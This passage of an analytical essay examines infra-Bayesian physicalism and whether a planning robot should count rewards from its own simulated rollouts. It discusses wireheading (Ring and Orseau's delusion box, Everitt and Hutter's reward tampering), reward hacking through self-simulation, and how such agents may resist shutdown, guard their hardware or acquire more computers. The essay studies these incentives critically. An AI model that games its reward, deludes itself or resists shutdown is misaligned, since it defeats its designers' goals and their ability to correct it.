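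### The best-off history sets the loss

A selfish agent cares only about its own observations and actions. It starts with an ordinary loss function L, which assigns a number to each complete history d, with lower numbers being better. Kosoy and Appel turn this into a loss that depends on which computations the world runs:

L_phys(y, α) = min over realized histories h of [max over complete histories d that continue h of L(d)].

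A history here includes the agent's latest action, and every assignment in α must agree on that action. For each realized history, the agent assumes the worst possible continuation. It then takes the lowest of the resulting losses, not a sum or average over runs.

Suppose the robot's working day has two deliveries, and its loss is the number of late parcels.

| Realized history | What happens | Loss with the worst continuation |
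|---|---|---|
| Street run | First parcel late, second on time | 1 |
| Short rollout | First parcel on time, then deleted | 1 |
| Unlucky short rollout | First parcel late, then deleted | 2 |
| Full-day rollout | Both parcels on time | 0 |

If the world runs only the first three, the robot's loss is 1. Adding the full-day rollout lowers it to 0, although nothing has changed on the street. A good simulated history can therefore entirely replace a worse real one.

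A rollout that stops early is at a disadvantage, because the agent assumes that the missing part would have gone as badly as possible. Kosoy and Appel suggest that this might help with predictors, because if a predictor stops all its simulations early, the simulated copies are not the best-off ones and drop out of the calculation. This doesn't always work. If the street robot had delivered both parcels late, the short rollout would have been the best-off history and would have set the loss at 1.

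The rule also weakens the robot's reasons to choose well when it runs many simulations. Suppose the day consists of a single delivery, so that every rollout is complete, and each trip is on time with probability 50% over the bridge and 60% by the long way. Without rollouts, taking the long way reduces the expected loss by 0.1. With nine rollouts, the loss is 1 only if all ten runs are late. If the traffic in each run is independent, this happens with probability about 0.001 for the bridge and 0.0001 for the long way, so the choice of road changes the expected loss by less than 0.001.

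So if a coin decides whether the planner runs rollouts, the robot will choose almost as if it were certain there are none. Under SIA, by contrast, the robot puts most of its credence on the outcome with nine rollouts. Kosoy and Appel expect that, in general, a hypothesis with a huge number of different copies will usually have little influence on what the agent does, since "whatever you do, everything happens anyway".

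A selfish agent of this kind would also be hard to threaten. If Dr. Evil refuses to surrender, his duplicate suffers but the original on the moon does not, and the agent counts only the better of the two histories.

*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* applies the rule to an agent that measures a quantum system, where the world may realize several histories with different results. Compared with the standard calculation, the agent typically gives more weight to results with low losses. The best achievable losses under the two methods converge in the long run if the agent can always get from any state to any other, but the difference can persist if its first measurement traps it permanently in one state.

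Kosoy and Appel call this loss function, which takes the best-off history, "somewhat arbitrary". Their framework would also accept one that added up non-negative rewards over all the different realized histories. Under that rule, a second good rollout would count for something even if the first had gone perfectly.

Simulations can count even for an agent that is not selfish. Kosoy told Filan that a paperclip maximizer of this type would want the universe to run computations that simulate a world full of paperclips. The framework does not distinguish between a thing and a simulation of it. A robot that wanted parcels to arrive, wherever they were, could satisfy its goal in a simulated city. Kosoy and Appel list a loss function that counts only copies in "baseline reality" as future research, but the 2021 article does not construct one.

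### When the loss matches a Cartesian agent's

The simplest case of agreement is a world that runs the agent through one complete history and realizes no other. The minimum is then over a single life, and the physicalist loss is just L(d). Kosoy and Appel prove a more general result, in which a Cartesian agent's expected loss matches the physicalist one exactly, for every policy, if three conditions hold:

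- *The environment is causal.* What the agent observes depends on its policy only through the actions it has actually taken.
- *The computer is truthful.* The results that the agent expects to see agree with its beliefs about what the programs output, including its own program.
- *The other computations are independent of the agent.* Beliefs about programs that do not involve the agent are the same whatever policy it follows, and any policy remains possible however those programs turn out.

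The third condition formalizes the no-entanglement assumption, and it matters when the agent has a general-purpose computer. It allows the agent to choose its policy after seeing the output of some of the computer's programs, but it excludes any program whose output depends on that policy. It therefore excludes the nine trials, because the reward from each depends on how the robot drives. A designer who wants the robot's loss to match a Cartesian agent's cannot describe the trials as independent calculations about a bridge.

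If the computer can run only the agent's own program, the first two conditions are enough. They imply that the agent can simulate itself only on histories it has already lived through. Replaying the morning adds nothing to the loss, because the world has already run the robot on those inputs.

Predictors break the first condition. If a predictor simulates a selfish agent in a situation that never arises outside the simulation, the agent can incur the loss from that situation as though it had lived through it. Kosoy and Appel do not consider this implication of their framework desirable. They call it an artifact and think that agents with other goals should be able to avoid it.

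### Why extra computation can never make things worse

Suppose an engineer wants the agent to avoid running a program in which someone suffers, and sets the loss at 5 if the world runs the program and 0 if it does not. Although the agent can be certain that a program is running, it can never rule one out, because a more detailed description of the universe might always reveal another computation. Kosoy's example to Filan was that something smaller than quantum fields might encode many suffering humans. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* makes the same point about observations. The highest probability that the world realizes a given history is always 1, so the informative number is the highest probability that it does not.

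Since the agent plans for the worst case, it assumes that the suffering program will run whatever the agent does. It expects a loss of 5 either way, so it has no reason to prevent the program from running. Kosoy and Appel prove that any loss function can be replaced with one that never rises when more computations run, without changing any of these worst-case expectations. They therefore require the loss function to have this property, and call the requirement the monotonicity principle.

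Kosoy illustrates the principle with an agent that has no memory and can have only two experiences, a red room and a green room. Its worst outcome must be a world that runs neither experience, and its best must be a world that runs both. It may prefer red to green, but it cannot prefer having no experience to having the green one. More generally, the principle implies that the destruction of everything that matters is the worst possible outcome, and that creating another, disconnected world can never do harm. For a selfish agent, this means that nothing is worse than death and that an extra copy of itself can never be bad. Kosoy and Appel note that this makes it harder to get a selfish agent to shut down.

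People don't seem to have preferences like these, since most of us can imagine a life or a world worse than nothing. A year later, Kosoy reviewed the article and called this the strongest objection to the framework. She said every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange.

The original article lists four responses. The most plausible, according to the article, is that people are not perfect physicalists, because our ancestors had no need to see their own minds as ordinary parts of nature. The formalism may also be wrong. Third, no agent can be sure that death is the end, so a person who prefers death to torture may be giving some weight to an afterlife. Finally, we could accept the principle and revise our preferences. A commenter on the article defended this last option, arguing that the wish not to exist is a side effect of strong evolved pressures to avoid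 certain kinds of suffering. That might explain where the preference came from, but a preference with an evolutionary explanation can still be reasonable.

Kosoy and Appel expect that an AI using the principle to serve a human user would produce results close to what the user wants in most realistic cases. One exception is a choice between destroying everything and something even worse. Another is an AI that creates separate worlds to satisfy different users. Alice's world might contain things that Bob considers atrocities, and the AI would give no weight to how bad that is for Bob.

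Kosoy has since proposed a version of the framework without the monotonicity principle. Roughly, it requires only that a hypothesis meet two conditions:

- if the output of one program determines whether another runs, the first program must run too;
- if two programs are logically equivalent, the world runs both or neither.

A new version of the bridge transform assumes that a program is not running unless the hypothesis contains a reason it must be, so hypotheses no longer have to allow for every possible extra computation. An agent can then assign a loss of 5 to a suffering program and act to prevent it from running.

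This removes the formal barrier, but finding out what is running is still difficult in practice. Kosoy says an agent can still learn that a program is running but cannot confidently learn that one is not. The change also barely affects the status of the robot's rollouts. If the planner rewrites the robot's program to run faster, and the new version gives the same output on every input, then running one counts as running the other under the second condition.

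Kosoy has also sketched a way to avoid the monotonicity requirement for an AI that serves a particular person. A "transcartesian" AI would treat its user as a Cartesian agent with a privileged place in the world, and would define its loss over the user's history of actions and observations. But the AI would again need bridge rules, this time for the user, and so would again risk being persuaded by an unlikely simulation hypothesis. Kosoy thinks this need not make the AI misaligned, because the user would find the same hypothesis persuasive.

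### Planning without counting the simulations

Counting simulated histories makes it hard to use simulations to learn. An agent that had to weigh the loss from every thought experiment could not experiment freely. Kosoy's later proposal for how a physicalist agent should learn addresses this by dividing the agent into three modules:

- The Simulator is a general-purpose computer that runs thought experiments, including rough simulations of possible plans.
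- The Learner tells the Simulator what to run, studies the results and writes a program for the Controller.
- The Controller runs that program and deals with the outside world in real time.

The Learner and Simulator work together in a training phase, without receiving any observations from outside. Deployment begins when the Controller starts running the finished program. The delivery robot, for example, would study simulated bridges in training and use the resulting driving program on the street.

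Under Kosoy's criterion, a Learner learns successfully if the average amount by which its policy's loss exceeds that of the best alternative shrinks towards zero as training time increases. The comparison at a given training time depends on how the three modules together would respond to the outside world, not on what happens as a result of the simulations. Suppose one Learner tests a driving program with gentle simulated trips, another tests it with simulated crashes, and both then write the same program for the Controller. Choosing one Learner over the other at that stage makes no difference to the comparison.

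The criterion leaves out physical effects, such as the heat from the Simulator's chips. It also leaves out what Kosoy calls "mindcrime", the direct contribution of the simulated computations to the agent's loss. She excludes these effects because accounting for them is usually incompatible with the unlimited experimentation that learning needs. An agent cannot in general learn about the physical world by trial and error, since one bad action may do permanent damage. It can learn about mathematics by running computations, given enough computing power, but only if it can treat these experiments as free of consequences.

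She also wants the Learner to be able to trust the other modules. Its policy should apply only to copies of the Learner connected to a working Simulator, because otherwise the reports it learns from could be false. The Controller must also be reliable, or the program the Learner writes would have no dependable connection to real cameras and wheels. As with the earlier rule about real memories, the agent takes responsibility only where it has reason to trust its information.

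Kosoy accepts that this departs from "priorism", her word for updatelessness, since a fully updateless agent would also count the consequences of its own thinking. She defends the departure with a principle from Yudkowsky, who used it to answer the complaint that some decision problems merely reward irrationality. He called a problem fair if the result depends only on what the agent decides, not on how it decides. Kosoy likewise says that the agent should not be judged on its internal thought process.

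The analogy is convincing for a predictor that punishes agents for using a certain algorithm, since the punishment is weak evidence about the quality of their decisions. It is less convincing for simulated minds. If a simulation contains someone who suffers, the suffering results from what the Learner decided to run, even though it made that decision while planning. Kosoy's argument from learning gives a practical reason to ignore such effects in the criterion, but it doesn't imply that they are harmless.

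The departure also affects some choices about mathematical facts. In a problem called counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a coin and, if it lands heads, asks the agent for money, explaining that on tails it would have paid the agent a larger sum, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay on heads. An updateless agent pays, because paying was the better policy before the toss. In the "logical" version, the result of a calculation replaces the coin toss. Kosoy says that if the game is repeated as the agent's computing time grows, her agents will endorse the deal when each round uses a new calculation, but not when the same one is reused indefinitely. Reuse matters because an agent that learns cannot keep treating a result as uncertain once it has worked it out.

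Kosoy considers whether something dangerous might develop inside a Simulator whose side effects nobody is counting. She thinks it would be unlikely to learn how to attack other computers without outside observations. Designers could also let the agent modify itself to become safer, though she says this would probably require carefully shaping its prior beliefs. Her argument is about what might escape from the Simulator, and it gives the Learner no reason to spare a simulated person. Designers who want that protection would need to add it separately, for example by screening programs with something like Yudkowsky's nonperson predicate before running them.

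## Whether simulated rewards should count towards the agent's goal

The robot can use a formal test to determine which computations the world runs, but not which of them matter to its goal. The last step of the argument for counting simulated outcomes as future experiences assumes that simulated rewards matter in the same way as real ones.

Suppose rewards can now take any value from 0 to 1, and the robot's battery has one charge left. It can use the charge to deliver a parcel, which will arrive slightly late and earn 0.6. Or it can stay in its dock, earn nothing, and run 999 simulations of itself making perfect deliveries, each with a reward of 1. None of the simulations has started, and the robot knows it is real.

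### Four kinds of goal

A designer could define the robot's goal over any of the following:

- *its own observations*: the rewards that the run now choosing will go on to observe;
- *the histories of all its copies*: the rewards in every run of its program, either added up or averaged;
- *its real history*: the rewards in the one run that controls actual wheels;
- *the state of the world*: what happens to actual parcels, whatever any run observes.

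| Goal | Deliver the parcel | Run the simulations | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own observations | 0.6 | 0 or 0.999 | Depends on what the robot expects |
| All copies, summed | 0.6 | 999 | Simulate |
| All copies, averaged | 0.6 | 0.999 | Simulate |
| Real history | 0.6 | 0 | Deliver |
| State of the world | 0.6 | 0 | Deliver |

The first row has two possible values because of the dispute about anticipation. The robot expects to see no reward if it expects to remain in the dock, but 0.999 if it thinks it is equally likely to find itself in any of the 1,000 runs. None of the other goals depends on what the robot expects to experience.

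Summing and averaging lead to different choices when the real work goes well. If the delivery earned 1 instead of 0.6, the averaging robot would make the delivery, because staying in its dock would score only 0.999, but the summing robot would still stay.

The robot's incentive to stay in the dock comes from the weight its goal gives to simulated histories, not from believing that it is probably a simulation. Suppose someone else has already simulated this moment 999 times, so the robot is 99.9% confident that it is in one of those simulations. If it cares only about its real history, delivering is worth 0.001 × 0.6 = 0.0006 and staying put is worth nothing, so it sets off. A robot that adds simulated rewards to real ones stays in the dock even when it is certain that it is real. The weight it gives to simulated rewards can be tiny, because 999 of them outweigh the delivery as long as each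 counts for more than about 0.06% of a real one.

### The delusion box

The closest formal result concerns agents that can control what they see. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined giving agents modelled on AIXI a "delusion box", a device between the world and the agent's sensors. At each step, the agent sends an action to the world and a program to the box. The world sends back an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result. At first the box passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can program it to show anything.

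Ring and Orseau asked which of four types of agent would use the box to control their own observations:

- A *reinforcement-learning agent* wants reward, which arrives as part of its observation. It programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. If it expects an average reward of r without the box, it starts using the box by the time its confidence that the box exists passes 1/(2 − r). For r = 0.6, that is about 71%.
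- A *goal-seeking agent* wants to observe that it has reached some goal, and the value of doing so halves with each step of delay. The box can supply the right observations directly. If this takes three steps and the real work takes ten, the agent uses the box once it is more than 1/128 confident that the box exists.
- A *prediction-seeking agent* wants to predict its next observation correctly, so it makes the box show an easily predictable sequence.
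- A *knowledge-seeking agent* wants to rule out as many possible environments as it can. A sequence that it wrote itself cannot help it distinguish between environments that contain a delusion box, so it mostly leaves its observations alone.

Ring and Orseau argue for these claims but do not fully prove them, and their argument about the knowledge seeker covers a version that already knows its true environment. They expect that a version that has to learn its environment would behave similarly. They also note that the reinforcement-learning agent only has to fake its reward, so it can still observe the rest of the world accurately. The goal seeker and the prediction seeker have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see what is happening in the world.

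The robot in its dock isn't deluded in either way. Its camera accurately shows an undelivered parcel, and it knows that the parcel will stay there. It has added 999 simulated observers, and the reward in each simulation correctly reflects what happened on the simulated street.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes wireheading from ordinary reward hacking. An agent wireheads when it interferes with how its reward is measured, as the users of the delusion box do. In ordinary reward hacking, the measurement works as designed but poorly captures what the designer intended. Running 999 easy deliveries is ordinary reward hacking, so the paper's recommended defence against wireheading, keeping the agent away from its reward signal, would not stop the robot from simulating.

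A robot that doesn't count simulated rewards can still have a reason to tamper with its real ones. Suppose it could alter its sensors so that it observed a reward of 1 without delivering anything. A goal defined over the rewards in its real history, or over its own observations, would favour tampering, since 1 is more than 0.6. Under a goal about actual parcels, tampering would be worth nothing because it delivers none.

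Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's program. They argue that, under reasonable conditions, a reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box then behaves like an agent whose only goal is to survive. It already receives the highest possible reward at every step, and it can lose this only if something changes its code. A summing robot would have a similar reason to guard its computer, and also a reason to acquire more computers, because every extra copy raises its total.

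### Goals about the world

An agent that can value things other than reward may still not care whether a parcel arrives. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI from rewards to a wide class of utility functions over the agent's whole history of actions and percepts. Such an agent could value variety or surprise, for example. But if two worlds would give it the same history, it has to value them equally, even if the parcel arrived in only one of them. Human values may not depend only on such a history. Kosoy told the podcast AXRP (2021) that they cannot necessarily be expressed in terms of a person's inputs and outputs.

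Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes a remedy in which the agent first learns a model of its environment from its observations and actions, then calculates utility from the state of that model. Hibbard compares this to his concern for his dogs. He can't see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges how happy they are from that belief. He has a motive to avoid delusions because they would stop him from knowing how the dogs are.

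In one of Hibbard's two worked examples, the environment contains three on/off variables. The agent observes two of them and scores a point whenever its action matches the third. The variables follow a fixed pattern, except that one of them has a 1% chance of breaking it at each step. The agent can overwrite its observations at any time. Hibbard proves that an agent with the correct model won't do so, because false readings would make its guesses about the third variable worse. He argues from examples and gives no general proof. He also notes that in a fully predictable environment, an agent that had learned the rules would no longer need accurate observations.

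A goal of this kind may not remove the incentive to simulate. Hibbard says that when he watches a film, he updates his model of a make-believe world and not his model of the real one, and that the two play very different roles in his motives. A robot that treated its rollouts like films would gain nothing by running them for their rewards. But Hibbard draws this separation when describing human motives, and his formal definition does not include it. In the definition, the designer writes a specification, such as "John Smith is healthy", and the agent looks for a match in its learned model. A thorough model of the world would include the robot's own computer. If "a parcel on a doorstep" also matched the data that represents a parcel in a rollout, the robot could again satisfy its goal without leaving the dock.

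*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) acknowledges that a utility function would ideally apply to the environment itself, but that an agent has only a model of the environment, so errors in the model become errors in the goal. An agent that mistook a simulated parcel for a real one would be making this kind of error, but an agent deliberately designed to count both would not be mistaken.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, help show why the goal has to leave out the agent's tampering with its reward signal. They divide the state of the world into an inner state, which includes facts such as the position of a chessboard, and a delusion, which describes what the agent has done to its reward signal. If utility depends only on the inner state, the agent gains nothing by deluding itself. But they also describe a utility function over the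 whole state that equals the reward after any tampering. An agent with this function wants to tamper as much as possible, although its goal is formally about the state of the world.

A goal about the state of the world can also be met through self-simulation. "As much reward as possible, computed anywhere" is such a goal, since computers are part of the world. In the last row of the table, delivery is the recommended action only because the goal in that row counts actual parcels and not simulated ones.

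Everitt and Hutter's main proposal is an agent that uses rewards as evidence about what is valuable. It may take an action only if the probabilities it assigns to the resulting rewards match those implied by its beliefs about the true utility function. In a test with 20 states, a reinforcement-learning agent always chose to delude itself into seeing the highest reward. Under most settings, the constrained agent could choose only states where the reward it saw was accurate. The constraint would not stop the robot from simulating, because the simulations don't change its own reward signal.

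They also suggest a family of utility functions that add up a score over every small part of the world, for designers who care about all places roughly equally. These functions work as intended only if delusion affects a small part of the agent's description of the world. That assumption may fail for a robot that can keep adding simulations. If part of a computer's memory can score as high as a real place, a large enough data centre could add more to the total than a city.

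### When thinking has effects of its own

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses causal diagrams to study the delusion box. In one hypothetical example, a self-driving car uses a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination, then stops driving. In another, an agent earns reward for collecting diamonds and can tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. Basing the reward on the agent's beliefs solves the second problem, because the agent still knows where the real diamonds are. But the program that calculates the reward must interpret those beliefs correctly, or the agent may look for beliefs that the program misinterprets.

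Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent's predictive model is private, so the model influences the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption fits a planner that uses its rollouts only as information. If the rollouts matter in their own right, running the model changes how well things are going before the agent acts. The diagrams would then need an arrow from planning to reward, and the proof that the agent has no incentive to tamper doesn't cover that case.

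In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring assume the opposite, that the environment computes the agent. They suggest picturing an agent as a patch of cells in the Game of Life, a grid on which simple rules switch cells on and off. A designer could give it the goal of maximising the number of cells that are on across the whole grid. Since the agent thinks by switching cells, its thoughts change its score. Orseau and Ring also ask which part of the whole computation defines who the agent is. A designer would have to answer that before the robot could add up the rewards of "its" copies.

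### The case for counting

If the rollouts contain experiences and those experiences belong to the robot, ignoring them looks arbitrary. The robot doesn't care less about a delivery because it happens on a Tuesday or in another district, and it is hard to see why the chip that runs the delivery should matter more than the day or the place. The simulated skid would feel the same whether or not any real wheels turned. The question is more pressing for a physicalist agent, to which computations are fundamental, as *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* explains. Such an agent needs a further reason to count only the computation connected to real wheels.

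Everitt and Hutter compare the choice to Nozick's experience machine, which offers a lifetime of pleasant illusions to anyone willing to become useless to the real world. A reinforcement-learning agent would enter the machine, but a utility agent would not. Many people side with the utility agent because they want to write a book, not just feel as if they had. But someone facing torture inside the machine would take little comfort in knowing it wasn't real. So the argument for counting simulated rewards is strong for things that matter because of how they feel, and weak for achievements. The robot's reward of 1 is for an achievement, delivering a parcel, and in a rollout that parcel doesn't exist.

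Even for an agent that cares about its own experiences, this argument alone does not establish a total of 999. The simulations must also be continuations of the agent's own life, which Weber's account makes doubtful, and each must add a separate experience. Under Unification, 999 identical simulations count as a single experience, so the sum falls to 1, which is still more than 0.6. If the robot instead averages over distinct histories, the real 0 and the simulated 1 give 0.5, which is less than 0.6, so it delivers the parcel. It could avoid this result by changing the weather slightly in each simulation, so that they no longer count as one.

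An agent that counts rewards from its rollouts also needs a view about what deleting a rollout means. Wyeth and Hutter discuss histories that stop partway, which one can treat either as the agent's death or as ignorance about what comes next. If rewards stop at death, an agent that gets positive rewards has reason to avoid dying, while one that gets only penalties has reason to seek it. A robot that summed rewards across its rollouts and lost a point for every minute of delay would therefore do best by deleting each rollout as soon as it began.

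### The case against counting

Kosoy's learning criterion ignores the effects of simulations so that the agent can experiment freely, and a planner that counts the rewards in its rollouts loses that freedom. Suppose nine simulated crashes, each with a reward of 0, would teach the robot enough to raise the reward for its real delivery from 0.6 to 1. A robot that counts only the real delivery runs the crashes. A robot that averages real and simulated rewards gets 0.6 if it runs no simulations and 0.1 if it runs the crashes, so it doesn't run them. For a robot that sums the rewards, the crashes don't lower the total, but nine easy simulated trips with a reward of 1 each would bring it to 9.6, while the crashes would bring it to only 1, so the robot runs the easy trips and learns nothing.

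Both robots choose tests by how pleasant the results will be, which makes the tests useless as evidence. This seems a decisive reason for a delivery robot not to count simulated rewards, because its designer wants parcels to arrive and has no reason to give it a competing goal. The robot makes no factual error by ignoring those rewards, just as the determined egoist in Newcomb's problem doesn't contradict himself.

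The argument is weaker for an agent that already cares about its own experiences. A simulated skid may hurt such an agent even if counting the pain makes planning harder. The agent would have to accept some painful simulations to learn from them, as people accept pain when they train for a race, or plan with rollouts too crude to produce any feeling.

### Self-interest and moral concern

If a simulation contains someone who can suffer, that suffering matters whether or not the robot might be, or might become, that person. This gives the robot a separate reason to avoid causing pain in a simulation, one it would have even if it correctly regarded every rollout as a stranger's life.

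Self-interest and moral concern apply to different minds. A detailed model of a city contains pedestrians as well as a robot. If the model were detailed enough for the pedestrians to have experiences, a crash on the simulated bridge could be worse for them than for the robot. Self-interest would lead the robot to count only its own copies, while moral concern would also include the pedestrians. If the pedestrians were conscious and the robot were not, concern for its own experiences would give the robot no reason to avoid the crash, but the moral objection would remain.

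An agent can have a selfish reason to do something that moral concern forbids. Kosoy and Appel's selfish loss function depends only on the best-off history, so an agent using it could run 998 miserable simulations alongside one perfect one and count the result as a complete success.

Moral concern also gives less reason to run the 999 simulations than the summed total suggests. A reward of 1 means that a parcel arrived on time, but the simulated robot could have had a miserable trip or felt nothing. Even if the simulated lives were pleasant, many people who accept a duty not to create suffering deny a duty to create happy lives. On their view, the robot should avoid cruel simulations and deliver the real parcel.

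A designer can protect simulated minds without making the planner count simulated rewards. In medical research, an ethics committee decides which trials may go ahead, but concern for the participants doesn't change how researchers calculate whether the drug worked. Something like the nonperson predicate could similarly decide which simulations may run, and the planner would then use the permitted rollouts only as evidence about the real bridge.
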